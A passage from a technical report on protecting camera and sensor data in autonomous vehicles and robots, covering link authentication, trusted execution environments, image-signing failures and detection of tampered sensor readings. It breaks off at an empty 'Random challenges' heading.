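The counter prevents replay. Suppose the host has just accepted frame 5,000. If someone resends frame 4,200, its tag is valid but its number is too low, so the host rejects it. Changing the number to 5,001 invalidates the tag. A frame from yesterday also fails because yesterday's session used a different key.

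The counter must not start again from zero under the same key. At 30 frames a second, a 16-bit counter would repeat after 36 minutes and a 32-bit counter after four and a half years. If every line of a 1,080-line image needed its own number, the 32-bit counter would repeat after 37 hours, so the two ends would have to agree on a new key before then.

Counters do not reveal a delay. If an attacker holds back every frame by half a second, the frames still arrive in the right order with correct tags, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. The host can detect the delay by comparing its own clock with a timestamp that the tag covers. Tags also cannot stop someone from cutting the cable. Authentication lets the host reject false images, but the vehicle still needs a safe response when images are missing.

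*Overview of security problems for CMOS Image Sensors for Automotive* (Ideguchi, Sato and Yoshida, 2025) lists seven threats to image sensors in cars, including altered image data, counterfeit sensors, false commands and manipulated light. The table combines several of these threats with the attacks described above.

| Attack | Access required | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the camera with an adapter or counterfeit sensor | Physical access to the camera's connector | Proof of identity |
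| Altering data while the real camera stays connected | Physical access to the cable | Frame tags |
| Sending false video over a shared network | A compromised unit on that network | Frame tags |
| Repeating old frames | The cable or the network | A counter that the tag covers |
| Sending false commands to the camera | The control wires or the network | Authenticated commands |
| Blinding the camera with a bright light | A position close to the lens | None of these |

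### The MIPI Camera Security Framework

MIPI Alliance (2024) announced a standard version of most of these steps in October 2024, after working with companies including Sony, Bosch and NVIDIA. Car makers previously had to use proprietary methods, which made it harder to combine one company's sensor with another's processor.

The first steps use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. According to MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework*, SPDM authenticates the components, sets up session keys and then carries changes to the security settings over the protected connection. The host can authenticate the sensor, or each can authenticate the other, using certificates or a key shared in advance. A shared key is simpler, but an attacker who extracts it from one end can impersonate the other end.

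Camera Service Extensions (CSE) 2.0 lets the sensor attach an authentication tag to each message, which typically holds one line of the image, or to each frame. The host can check a tagged line roughly 30 microseconds after it starts to arrive. If only the frame is tagged, the host must wait about 33 milliseconds for the complete image or start processing it before knowing whether it is genuine.

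CSE 2.0 offers two *cipher suites*, or sets of cryptographic algorithms. The "efficiency" suite uses AES-CMAC and is meant for sensors with limited hardware, typically those sending less than 2 gigabits per second. The "performance" suite uses AES-GMAC, with optional encryption, and suits faster sensors that have dedicated circuits. AES-GMAC can process many 16-byte blocks at once, while AES-CMAC must process them in order because each step depends on the previous result.

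Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the pictures but does not replace the tag. With AES-CTR, the encryption method in this suite, an attacker can flip a bit of a pixel by flipping the same bit of the encrypted data, without needing to read the pixel. Elias and Pisipati (2024), in *Streamlining Camera Security Validation Framework Using Synopsys MIPI CSE v2.0 VIP*, explain that the tag covers the header and pixels, while encryption covers only the pixels. They also note that the framework's main security profiles leave out AES-CMAC, so a buyer of a low-cost sensor should confirm that the processor supports the same suite.

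The standard also lets a sensor protect only part of the frame, or none of it. If a system protected only every fourth line, an attacker could rewrite the other three quarters of the picture. The image-scaling attacks described earlier show how risky this could be, since some resizing methods read only 2.4% of a frame's pixels. Because a product can support CSE 2.0 without protecting the whole frame, a buyer should also require tags that cover all of it.

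The sensor creates the tag and the main processor checks it, so the bridge chips between them can pass the data along without the key. MIPI Alliance contrasts this with MACsec, a common protection for Ethernet, which secures each hop separately and so requires trust in every device along the way.

Protection for the sensor's control channel took longer to standardise. The host uses this channel, usually a pair of wires called I2C, to set exposure and other options. In 2024 MIPI Alliance expected to finish the specification, called CCISE, by the end of that year, but released it in December 2025, according to the alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. CCISE adds tags and optional encryption to commands. Without it, an attacker could order an exposure so long that the picture turns white, and the sensor would send that picture with a valid tag.

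Security slows startup because a camera cannot send protected video until both ends of the link have agreed on a key. The MIPI Alliance planned updates for 2026 that would halve the number of handshake operations. Only MIPI members can obtain the security specifications, which limits independent review, although the underlying algorithms are public NIST standards.

### Which products support it

OMNIVISION (2025) made the clearest claim for a sensor when it announced that its 8-megapixel automotive model, the OX08D20, matches CSE 2.0. The company planned to send samples in November 2025 and start mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026.

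OMNIVISION's *OX08D10 8-megapixel product brief* (2023) claims that this older sensor complies with CSE 2.0, but the brief came out seven months before the date MIPI Alliance gives for that version. OMNIVISION also later listed CSE 2.0 as one of the newer sensor's improvements over the OX08D10. The older sensor may have followed a draft, so a buyer should ask which edition it implements and test it with the intended processor.

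Sony offers comparable functions as options on two automotive sensors. For the IMX828, Sony (2025) lists public-key authentication of the camera, detection of altered images and protection of control messages. Sony (2025) lists the same three functions for the IMX775, which monitors the driver and passengers and was planned for mass production in spring 2026. Neither announcement mentions CSE 2.0, so the sensors may not work with another company's implementation.

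The evidence is weaker for processors, which must verify a sensor's tags before the tags provide any protection. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) describes ready-made circuit designs for CSE 2.0 that Synopsys sells to chip makers. NVIDIA worked with Synopsys on sample data for testing implementations, and Qualcomm, Mobileye and Renesas helped develop the framework. In their statements, none of these companies identifies a processor on sale that can check the tags.

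Buyers also cannot yet ask for a certificate specific to automotive image sensors. GlobalPlatform's *Automotive Specific SESIP Profiles* (2026) lists a security-evaluation profile for these sensors that reached its second draft in April 2026 and is due for final publication in late 2026 or early 2027.

### What authentication costs

PlaxidityX warns that authenticating or encrypting video might drastically reduce performance. The extra data is a small part of the cost. In the 1920 by 1080 camera described at the start, a line at 10 bits a pixel takes up 1,920 × 10 / 8 = 2,400 bytes. A 16-byte tag on each line adds:

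16 / 2,400 ≈ 0.67%

One tag per frame would add less than 0.001%. Both figures exclude any extra headers a protocol may need.

The computing load is larger, because the sensor and the host must each process every byte, about 78 MB (0.62 gigabits) per second for this camera. The table compares this camera with the OX08D20 in one of its fastest modes, using the resolution, bit depth and frame rate from OMNIVISION's *OX08D20 8-Megapixel Product Brief* (2025).

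| | 1920 × 1080, 10 bits, 30 frames/s | 3840 × 2160, 20 bits, 60 frames/s |
|---|---|---|
| Data per line | 2,400 bytes | 9,600 bytes |
| Increase from a 16-byte tag per line | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| Tags per second | 32,400 | 129,600 |
| Data to authenticate per second | 78 MB | 1,244 MB |

The larger sensor needs proportionally less extra bandwidth, because its lines are longer, but 16 times as much computation.

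*Signing Right Away* describes an AES-CMAC circuit, built on a programmable chip, that took about ten million clock cycles to tag one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels. To tag 30 frames a second, the chip would have to run at 300 MHz or more, which was too fast for that design. The paper concludes that such general-purpose chips cannot authenticate high-resolution video in real time.

That conclusion is too broad for a test of one circuit. At 10 bits a pixel, the frame contains 184,800 blocks of 16 bytes, so the circuit took about 54 cycles per block. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, so a circuit that completed one round per cycle would need about 11 cycles per block and could process the same video at roughly 61 MHz. The result does show that a designer must plan for authentication from the start.

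Dedicated hardware should cope with much faster sensors. Synopsys' *MIPI CSE2 Security Module* lists speeds of up to 26 or 60 gigabits per second, depending on the link type, while the OX08D20 mode in the table needs about 10. Synopsys' figures are the vendor's claims and don't cover the power or heat that the circuit adds to a small camera.

### Before the tag and after the check

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes protection that runs from the sensor's chip to the main processor's chip. Malicious code inside either chip can change the picture without causing any authentication tag to fail verification.

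Firmware in the sensor can falsify the data before it reaches the tagging circuit. Hallyburton and Pajic's lidar implant worked at this point, so tagging the lidar's output would not have exposed it. Storing the key in a separate circuit stops malware from stealing it, but the malware can still pass false data to that circuit. Neustadter and Kalra write that the MIPI framework also supports attestation, which could reveal unapproved firmware.

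The host's ISP, drivers and preprocessing code all handle the image after the processor has checked the tag. Zhou and colleagues' implant altered frames just before they reached openpilot's neural network, so a protected link would not have stopped it. In the fictional delivery robot, eight components can directly change the camera images. The sensor acts before the tag exists, and the other seven can act after the check. Link authentication would keep out a stranger with an adapter but would not restrict any of those eight components.

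Checking the tag later could catch more tampering, but the check has to come before the ISP changes the pixels. If the camera driver handled the raw frame before a separate circuit verified the tag, the circuit could detect the driver's changes, provided the driver had no access to the session key. The tag matches only the pixels that the sensor sent, so even an untampered frame fails the check once the ISP has corrected the colours and reduced the noise.

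## Isolating drivers and preprocessing in trusted hardware

In the fictional delivery robot, seven components can still change a camera image after the processor has checked its authentication tag. Some of them, such as the Wi-Fi driver, don't need access to the image. The builder can first remove their access, then use trusted hardware to protect the components that must handle the image.

### Restricting devices and drivers

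Camera receivers, Wi-Fi chips and many other devices write to memory without going through the main processor. Malicious firmware in a Wi-Fi chip could therefore overwrite a camera frame. An *input-output memory management unit* (IOMMU) can prevent this by checking every address a device uses against a table of the memory that device may access.

These tables divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. A raw frame of 2,592,000 bytes needs 633 pages, with 768 bytes left over in the last one. The camera receiver's table lists those pages and the Wi-Fi chip's table omits them, so the IOMMU blocks the Wi-Fi chip from writing to them. The driver should not store other data in the leftover 768 bytes, because the receiver could overwrite it.

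The operating system fills in the tables, so malicious kernel code can give any device access to any page. Linux can also delay removing old permissions to save time, which might briefly let a device rewrite a frame that software has already checked. A strict mode prevents this but is somewhat slower.

An IOMMU restricts devices but not programs on the main processor, so a malicious kernel driver can still write to all kernel memory. The builder can prevent this by running the driver in its own virtual machine or as a separate process with access only to its own device and buffers. Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, uses separate virtual machines for network and USB devices. The IOMMU is still necessary, because an isolated driver could otherwise make its device write to memory that the driver itself cannot reach.

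If the robot's builder isolated the camera driver in this way, malicious code in the driver could still falsify images but could no longer reach the lidar packets. The robot could then compare the two sensors' data to check for tampering by that driver. The kernel or hypervisor that enforces the separation could still change both the images and the packets.

### A frame's route through TrustZone

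Arm TrustZone, the trusted execution environment (TEE) in most phones, is designed for cases where the kernel is compromised. It divides the processor into a *normal world*, which runs an operating system such as Android, and a *secure world*, which runs a small trusted system such as OP-TEE. One hardware controller assigns regions of memory to the two worlds, and another assigns devices (Park, Zhai and colleagues, 2018, *StreamBox-TZ*).

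To protect a frame all the way to the model, the secure world has to control every stage in the table below.

| Stage | What the secure world must control | What a compromised operating system could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The wires that carry its settings | Change the exposure or crop |
| Receiver | The circuit that accepts frames | Send frames to the wrong memory |
| Frame buffers | The memory, and every device's access to it | Rewrite a frame between two stages |
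| ISP | Its driver and tuning file | Alter the colours or supply an old frame |
| Preprocessing | The code and its constants | Change the resizing or normalising |
| Accelerator | Its commands and memory | Run the model on a different tensor |
| Result | The connection to the program that acts on it | Replace "pedestrian" with "clear road" |

A robot's steering software usually runs in the normal world, where a compromised operating system can change the model's output without altering its input. The secure world could add an authentication tag to the output, but the program that checks the tag would also have to run somewhere safe, such as on a separate brake controller.

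Even when the secure world controls every stage, it may depend on the normal world for processor time, power or clock signals. A compromised operating system could then delay or stop frames. The brake controller should treat a late result as a fault.

Ordinary apps also need the camera. Some chips have several copies of a device, so one can be reserved for the secure world. If a chip has only one ISP, the two worlds must take turns using it, and the secure world must reset it each time it takes over to clear any settings the operating system left behind.

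### How much of the driver to trust

The secure world also needs drivers for the devices it controls, and this has limited its use with cameras. In *Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone*, Guo and Lin (2021) wrote that popular secure-world systems still could not use cameras, flash storage or display controllers after almost a decade of development.

A builder could move a Linux driver into the secure world, but would also have to move much of the kernel, which the driver depends on. Guo and Lin estimate that this could add hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A flaw in any of those lines might let an attacker take over the secure world, including the keys it stores. If the driver stays outside, the trusted code remains small, but a malicious driver can alter each frame before the secure world receives it.

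Authentication tags from the sensor would reveal such changes, but most cameras don't produce them. Trimming the driver by hand is also laborious. Guo and Lin estimate that it would take many months for the Raspberry Pi 3's camera, with at least 11,000 lines of code to port and at least 5,000 more to replace kernel services.

Their alternative, a *driverlet*, reuses the driver's exchanges with the device but not the driver's code. On a trusted machine, the developer runs the full driver for each job the secure world will need, such as taking one picture. A recorder logs every command, reply and interrupt, and identifies which values may vary. The developer signs the resulting template. A small program in the secure world later sends the same commands and compares the replies with the template. If the template specifies a status of 1 and the device returns 2, the program resets the device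 and tries again.

The replay program has about 1,000 lines. Guo and Lin recorded templates for taking 1, 10 or 100 pictures at three resolutions. Once they had built the tools, they needed one to three days for each device. The method does not suit devices whose behaviour depends on the data they carry, such as some Wi-Fi chips.

The method was also slow, taking 2.1 to 3.6 seconds per picture in the evaluation. The paper's introduction gives 2.1 pictures *per second*, but a complete test program took 3.7 seconds to capture and store a picture, which supports the slower figure. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel more than 3 metres between pictures. Guo and Lin propose the method for surveillance that samples images occasionally, where such delays matter less.

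The Raspberry Pi 3 lacks the TrustZone memory controller, so the experiment tested the driverlets' function and speed without the memory protection they are meant to rely on. The design also assumes that the driver is not malicious during recording. If a supplier's driver sent harmful settings to the camera then, the developer would sign a template that contained them.

### Moving the trusted code into the camera

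*ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists three attacks that TrustZone does not protect a camera against: breaking into the secure world's software, replacing the sensor, and tapping the wires to the sensor or memory. The paper's alternative puts the sensor, ISP, video encoder and signing key into one sealed camera module. A small controller inside the module replays recorded driver commands, much as a driverlet does, and ignores other commands from the main computer during a protected recording.

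Storing whole frames inside the module would require a lot of memory, so ProvCam keeps them in the main computer's untrusted memory. It hashes each frame when it leaves the module and again when it returns. If the two hashes differ, the module does not sign the video.

The hashes differed even when nobody had changed the frame, because the ISP and encoder handle the pixels in different orders. In a simplified example, the ISP writes two rows of four pixels in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, while the encoder reads them in blocks as 1, 2, 5, 6, 3, 4, 7, 8. ProvCam therefore collects a few rows at a time and puts the pixels back in their original order before computing the second hash. At 720p (1280 by 720 pixels), the buffer for this is about one forty-fifth the size of one that holds the whole frame.

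The prototype recorded 720p video at 60 frames a second with negligible loss of performance. It would add about 54 million transistors to a camera, roughly 0.3% of the number in a modern phone processor. It used up to 0.59 watts more than the original design's 5.27 watts. Liu and colleagues estimate that the prototype's trusted software has about 68,000 lines of code, compared with 681,000 for a similar camera using OP-TEE.

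The ProvCam prototype runs on a programmable-chip development board and lacks the sealed package meant to stop physical attacks. Nobody in the study tried to break into a finished module, so the claim that ProvCam resists all the listed attacks rests on its design.

ProvCam is also better suited to recording evidence than to live control. It signs a video only when the recording ends, so a robot would have to act on each frame before there was a signature to check. A builder could change the design to tag every frame as it leaves the module, but the robot would still have to decode and resize the video safely.

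### Protecting the processing after capture

Other systems protect the later steps. StreamBox-TZ, by Park and colleagues, sorts, filters and adds up sensor readings in the secure world. The untrusted operating system decides when each operation runs, but it receives random reference numbers instead of the data. This division adds just 5,000 lines to the trusted code.

On an eight-core HiKey board, a small Arm computer, it processed up to 144 MB per second. The isolation reduced throughput by less than 25%, and decrypting the incoming data reduced it by a further 4% to 35%. The camera described at the start produces 78 MB per second, but the speeds are not directly comparable because image processing needs different operations. The researchers had to emulate the secure input because their version of OP-TEE lacked the necessary drivers. They assume that the sensors can be trusted, and they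 exclude systems with tight control loops, such as a robot's steering.

*Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) protects a speech model and the recordings it processes. It runs the speech software in an *enclave*, an isolated area of memory with its own processor core. The secure world reads the microphone and passes the sound to the enclave. Because the speech software runs outside the secure world, a flaw in it is less likely to expose what the secure world contains.

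With protection, the model took 387 milliseconds to process 100 one-second recordings, compared with 379 milliseconds without it, and its accuracy stayed at 75%. These times exclude collecting audio from the microphone. Entering the secure world takes about 0.3 milliseconds, so collecting a recording could add more delay than the isolation does, but the delay would still be tiny compared with a second of speech.

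| System | What it protects | Trusted software | Measured speed | Test hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Lin's driverlets | Taking pictures | About 1,000 lines, plus OP-TEE | 2.1–3.6 seconds per picture | Raspberry Pi 3 |
| *ProvCam* | Capture, ISP and video encoding | About 68,000 lines in total | 60 frames per second at 720p | Programmable-chip board |
| *StreamBox-TZ* | Calculations on sensor readings | 5,000 lines, plus OP-TEE | Up to 144 MB per second | HiKey |
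| *Offline Model Guard* | Speech processing and the model | No line count; includes a small operating system and secure-world code | 387 milliseconds for 100 seconds of speech | HiKey 960 |

Liu and colleagues put OP-TEE alone at about 350,000 lines of code, so a system that adds 1,000 lines to it does not necessarily have less trusted code than ProvCam. None of the four tests covers a complete path from a camera to a model's answer.

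### Protected virtual machines and accelerators

Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), a feature of newer processors, runs software in protected virtual machines called *realms*, whose memory the main operating system and hypervisor cannot read or change. A realm could hold a large driver without exposing the secure world to all the driver's flaws. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) reports an overhead of at most 22% when running image classifiers, voice recognition and chat assistants in CCA. Its main aim was to keep the models secret, which is easier than getting camera frames into a realm unaltered.

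A further difficulty is that a model in a protected virtual machine may need an accelerator outside it. *SoK*, a July 2026 survey of AI on mobile devices (not the self-driving survey mentioned earlier), describes two approaches for language models on phones. TZ-LLM puts a minimal part of the accelerator's driver in the secure world, while FlexServe lets the accelerator switch between the secure and normal worlds. Both are meant to protect the model's weights and intermediate results from a compromised kernel.

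In data centres, accelerators usually connect through PCI Express, a fast link inside a computer. A standard called TDISP lets a protected virtual machine authenticate such a device, encrypt the link and lock the device's settings against changes by the host. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's memory directly. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed processor extensions for this. A CSI-2 camera does not connect through PCI Express, so TDISP can protect a tensor sent to an accelerator but not a raw frame sent from the sensor.

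### Checking what happened to a signed image

A camera's signature, like a tag on the sensor link, stops matching once later steps change the pixels. The simplest remedy is to keep the signed original and repeat the processing on another computer to check the result, as in the preprocessing tests described earlier. This works well for a robot's builder, but a person who sends a cropped photograph to an insurer may not want to reveal what was cropped out.

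A second option is a signed record of each edit. C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of media, attaches a signed *manifest* that can list the device, the time and later edits. An editing program can add an entry containing the hash of its input, the operation and the hash of its output. With invented two-character hashes, the records for a tensor might read:

Camera: signed A1

Resize to 224 × 224: A1 → B7

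Normalise: B7 → C4

A recipient who has a tensor with hash C4 can trace it back to the camera. The records must include every setting, since "crop" alone would not reveal whether the program had cut out a pedestrian. They are only as trustworthy as the program that signs them. *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a TEE to help generate detailed records of a video's history. Its project page describes an Android app that records the video, a server protected by Intel's SGX that processes it, and a separate viewer that verifies it.

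StreamBox-TZ keeps similar records for sensor readings. A remote verifier replays the records, without the underlying data, to check that the right operations ran in the right order. The times in the records also show how long after the signal to calculate a result the result leaves. Each device produced 300 to 400 records per second, and the verifier could replay 57,000 per second on one processor core, enough for at least 140 devices.

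The third option, a *zero-knowledge proof*, does not rely on a trusted editing program. It is a piece of data which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For an edited image y, the sender proves that they know an original image x and a signature s such that:

Verify(camera's public key, x, s) = true, and y = T(x)

T is a permitted transformation, such as resizing to a stated size. The recipient learns that y came from a signed image, x, but doesn't see x itself. The recipient must choose the permitted transformations carefully, because if any crop is allowed, a pedestrian could be cropped out and the proof would still be valid.

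These proofs take a long time to produce. In ProvCam's comparison of earlier systems, PhotoProof, from 2016, took 673.5 seconds for one image of 128 by 128 pixels. A 1920 by 1080 frame has about 127 times as many pixels. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, one frame would take almost 24 hours.

Later methods are much faster. VerITAS, a 2024 system by Datta, Chen and Boneh, took just over 13 minutes to prove edits to a 90 MB image of about 30 megapixels, or just over three minutes if the signing device could do more of the work. Checking a proof took less than a second. These times are practical for a news photograph or an insurance claim, but a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce about 5,400 more frames during a three-minute proof.

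### *Signing Right Away* as a proposal

*Signing Right Away* combines several of these ideas in a design for phones and cameras. The sensor sends authenticated, encrypted frames, and a TEE decrypts, processes and signs them with a C2PA manifest. This is meant to keep unsigned pictures out of any memory the ordinary operating system can reach.

The white paper claims that the design "guarantees" a picture's origin, but its prototype covered only the tagging circuit and the link to a Raspberry Pi. The Raspberry Pi's receiver did not support the intended data type for the tags, so the developer had to send them as image data. Signing inside a TEE is the fourth of five planned stages, and support for commercial phones is the fifth.

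The design also leaves unclear how the ISP would process encrypted frames. The encrypted stream is supposed to pass from the ISP to the TEE for decryption, but an ISP cannot correct colours or reduce noise in encrypted pixels. The TEE would have to either decrypt each frame first and control the ISP, or do the ISP's work itself. Both options bring back the problem of large drivers in trusted code, and the paper gives no estimate of how much code its TEE would need.

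The idea is still plausible. *Signing Right Away* cites Truepic, which has used Qualcomm's TEE and ISP to produce authenticated photographs on phones. A buyer can reasonably use the paper as a checklist for a secure camera, but it isn't evidence that such a camera works.

### How signing and trusted hardware have failed

Attackers have already broken several systems. The cases differ in what failed and in how much access the attacker needed.

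| Case | What failed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Canon, 2010, and Nikon, 2011 | Secrecy of the keys inside cameras | A camera, and a way to read its firmware or memory |
| Nikon, 2025 | The rule for which pictures the camera would sign | A camera and a prepared file on its memory card |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Secrecy of data and attestation keys in server TEEs | Physical access to the server, and control of its operating system |

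ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, extracted the keys that Canon and Nikon cameras used to mark genuine photographs, then made altered pictures that passed the manufacturers' own checks. In one version of Canon's system, all cameras of the same model shared a key, so extracting it from one camera was enough to forge pictures from the others. *Signing Right Away* proposes keeping a unique key for each device inside a TEE. That would make extraction harder and limit the damage from a single stolen key, although Liu and colleagues note that attackers have broken into TrustZone's secure world before.

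In 2025, a camera user, Adam Horshack, found a way to make Nikon's Z6III camera put a valid signature on practically any image, including an AI-generated one, without a stolen key. Nikon had added C2PA signing to the camera, which can also combine a new exposure with an earlier picture on the memory card. The camera signed the combined picture even if the earlier one had no signature, so Horshack only had to make the new exposure almost black.

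Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 and revoked the certificates it had issued. The revocation warned recipients about forgeries, but it also meant they could no longer rely on the signatures of genuine photographs signed with the same certificates. A better-protected key would not have prevented the forgery, because the camera itself signed the false picture. The same danger exists in any sensor that can load stored images for testing, as Raspberry Pi's AI Camera can. Such a sensor should not sign its output while the test function is active.

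For TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory module and its main board. The processors encrypted their memory, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted values. The researchers watched for repeated values and used them to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with these attestation keys could make an unprotected computer appear to be a genuine TEE, and might be able to forge the edit records of an SGX server like Vronicle's.

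The attack does not work over the internet, and the researchers did not test it on TrustZone phones or robots. Still, it supports Liu and colleagues' warning about tapped memory wires. Liu's group wrote in 2024 that stopping such attacks would require memory encryption that also detects altered and replayed data, and that they knew of no available camera system with this protection.

In all of these attacks, the attacker started with physical possession of the device, so they are a weak argument against using a TEE to protect a locked robot from network malware. They matter much more to a court, newspaper or insurer, because the person who submits a picture usually owns the camera. These recipients should check whether the manufacturer has revoked the camera's certificate and, for important decisions, ask for evidence that does not come from the same device.

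## Detecting tampering from the data

If an implant is in approved firmware, its false data leaves the sensor with a valid authentication tag, and trusted hardware processes it correctly. The remaining option is to look for signs of tampering in the data itself. This is harder than a reference-tensor test, in which the tester can calculate the right answer in advance. No one can do that for a robot's next camera frame, so checks on live data have to rely on other sensors, the laws of motion or known properties of the sensor.

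### Comparing overlapping measurements

No sensor is exact, so it helps to treat each measurement as a range. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Keith Marzullo developed a method for combining such ranges when some sensors may be wrong. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The method finds every value that lies in at least that many ranges, then reports the smallest range that covers them all.

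Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and at most one of them is false:

Sensor A: 9.5 to 10.5 metres

Sensor B: 9.8 to 11 metres

Sensor C: 39 to 41 metres

The true distance must lie in at least two of these ranges. Only A and B overlap, so the result is 9.8 to 10.5 metres. Averaging the midpoints of the three ranges would have put the obstacle about 20 metres away.

A subtler attacker would keep the false reading close to the correct ones. If C reports 10.4 to 12 metres, every value from 9.8 to 11 metres lies in at least two ranges, so the result widens to that interval but still contains the true distance. A robot that plans for the nearest possible obstacle would behave as before.

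The guarantee fails if one compromised driver controls both B and C. The driver can report 38.5 to 40 metres for B and 39 to 41 metres for C. The method then returns 39 to 40 metres and discards the only sensor whose readings were not falsified. An assessor should therefore use the inventory to count how many sensors' readings each component could falsify.

With only two sensors, a comparison can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. This is one reason Hallyburton and Pajic, whose test vehicle hit a barrel even though its cameras had not been compromised, rank such comparisons below protecting the sensor and verifying its code. As a precaution, a robot with two sensors can treat a space as occupied if either one reports an obstacle. A single compromised sensor then can't hide a pedestrian, but it can stop the robot at any time by reporting one who isn't there.

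### Why half the sensors is the limit

Most robots combine sensors that measure different things, such as position and speed. Research on *secure state estimation* asks when software can still work out the true state of such a system from partly false data. In 2014 Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi showed that this is possible only if fewer than half the sensors are compromised. Without ordinary noise, the model is:

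x(t + 1) = A x(t)

yᵢ(t) = cᵢ x(t) + eᵢ(t)

The state x might be a robot's position and speed, and A describes how they change from one moment to the next. Sensor i produces the reading yᵢ, and cᵢ describes which part of the state it measures. The error eᵢ is zero unless the sensor is compromised, in which case the attacker chooses its value.

A system is *observable* if its sensors' readings over time are enough to determine its state. Recovering the true state when any q sensors may be compromised requires the system to remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

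Locating a robot when q sensors may be compromised requires more than 2q sensors in total, because the same data can have two explanations. The robot could be at 10 metres with one group of q sensors giving false readings, or at 40 metres with a different group of q giving false readings. Only sensors outside both groups can rule out one of these explanations.

Having fewer than half the sensors compromised may still not be enough. Take a robot with two position sensors and a speedometer, one of which may be false. Removing both position sensors leaves only the speedometer, which cannot determine the robot's position. With the state written as (position, speed) and readings 0.1 seconds apart, the coefficients for two successive readings are:

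Position sensor: (1, 0) and (1, 0.1)

Speedometer: (0, 1) and (0, 1)

The position sensor gives two different equations, which are enough to find both position and speed, while the speedometer gives the same equation twice, and that equation doesn't include position. An attacker could therefore add 5 metres to every reading from one of two position sensors, and both would still agree with the speedometer. The software could not identify which position sensor was wrong.

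### Estimating trust over time

These methods judge each sensor on a single calculation or a short series of readings, without considering its earlier record. *Trust estimation* instead keeps a running record of how well each source agrees with the others. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, apply it to drones that watch the ground with cameras and share the positions of the objects they detect. They assume the attacker controls some of the drones from inside the network, where cryptography no longer helps.

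Each drone predicts what its neighbours should have seen, given their positions and fields of view, and compares the prediction with their reports. The comparison gives a value v, from 0 for contradiction to 1 for agreement, and a confidence c. A *Beta distribution*, which describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1 using two numbers, α and β, represents the trust in each neighbour. In simplified form:

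new α = α + c × v

new β = β + c × (1 − v)

estimated trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose a drone starts with α = 4 and β = 1, so its trust is 0.8. Ten contradictions, each made with full confidence, raise β to 11, and its trust falls to 4/15, about 0.27.

The software then uses trust to weight the reported positions. Suppose two drones with trust 0.8 place a lorry 10 and 10.2 metres along a road, while the distrusted drone places it at 14 metres. If all three measurements are equally precise, the weights are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the combined position is 10.66 metres, compared with 11.4 metres for a plain average. The false report still shifts the estimate by more than half a metre, so it is safer to exclude a source once its trust is very low.

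In a simulation with 25 drones, some began reporting false objects after 1.5 seconds. Even with trust estimation, precision, the share of reported objects that are real, fell at first, then returned to its pre-attack level. A brief attack could succeed before the estimates adjust. The trust estimates were nearly 80% accurate, which measures how close they came to the right answers, not the share of compromised drones identified. Accuracy improved with more drones, but the method could not detect false objects in areas that only one drone could see.

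Hallyburton and Pajic's other 2025 study, *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, applies trust estimation to networks such as those in smart cities. It uses lidar data to estimate what each participant can see, so a sensor whose view is blocked by a lorry does not lose trust for missing a pedestrian behind it. The researchers report that the method significantly reduced errors under attack and accurately detected compromised participants.

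Trust estimation is still subject to the half-the-sensors limit, because compromised sources that support one another can look trustworthy. In the drone simulations, the trust estimates became less accurate as the share of compromised drones rose. In the fictional delivery robot, a malicious kernel driver could coordinate the false camera and lidar data perfectly and also interfere with the trust calculation.

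### Checking data against physical motion

A false measurement may also conflict with how the vehicle is moving. Akowuah and Kong define a *physical invariant* as a property that always holds for a physical system because its state changes according to physical laws. For example, if a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a fixed barrel and its lidar completes ten scans a second, the barrel should be 15 centimetres closer in each scan.

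A single mismatch could be noise, so detectors often add mismatches up. One common rule, the *cumulative sum*, is:

new total = max(0, old total + size of mismatch − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 4 centimetres and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 10 centimetres. If malware makes the barrel appear to approach by only 9 centimetres per scan, each mismatch is 6 centimetres and adds 2 to the total. The alarm sounds at the sixth scan, after 0.6 seconds. If the malware keeps each mismatch to 4 centimetres, the total stays at zero. After 50 scans, or 5 seconds, the barrel appears 2 metres farther away than it is. A smaller allowance would limit this drift but cause more false alarms.

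*Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) derives a vehicle's expected behaviour from its physical properties, its control program and the laws of physics. The paper applies the resulting checks to eleven vehicles, including quadcopters and ground rovers. The checks detected attacks on sensors, on the signals to motors and other actuators, and on control settings, with very little extra computation. In *SAVIOR* (2020), Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues built more robust physical checks into two popular open-source controllers, one for aerial vehicles and one for ground vehicles.

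Both approaches need a reference that hasn't been tampered with. An attacker who controls both the suspect sensor and the wheel sensors that supply the expected speed can make the false readings agree. The code that compares the readings must also run where the attacker can't alter it, such as on a separate brake controller.

Physical models also predict the vehicle's own movement better than they predict its surroundings. A model can predict how a gyroscope should respond to a turn, but not whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Checking lidar scans against the vehicle's motion could reveal the reversed scans described earlier. Malware that can read the scans could evade this check by estimating the vehicle's movement from fixed objects such as walls, then shifting a false pedestrian to match in each scan.

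### Random challenges

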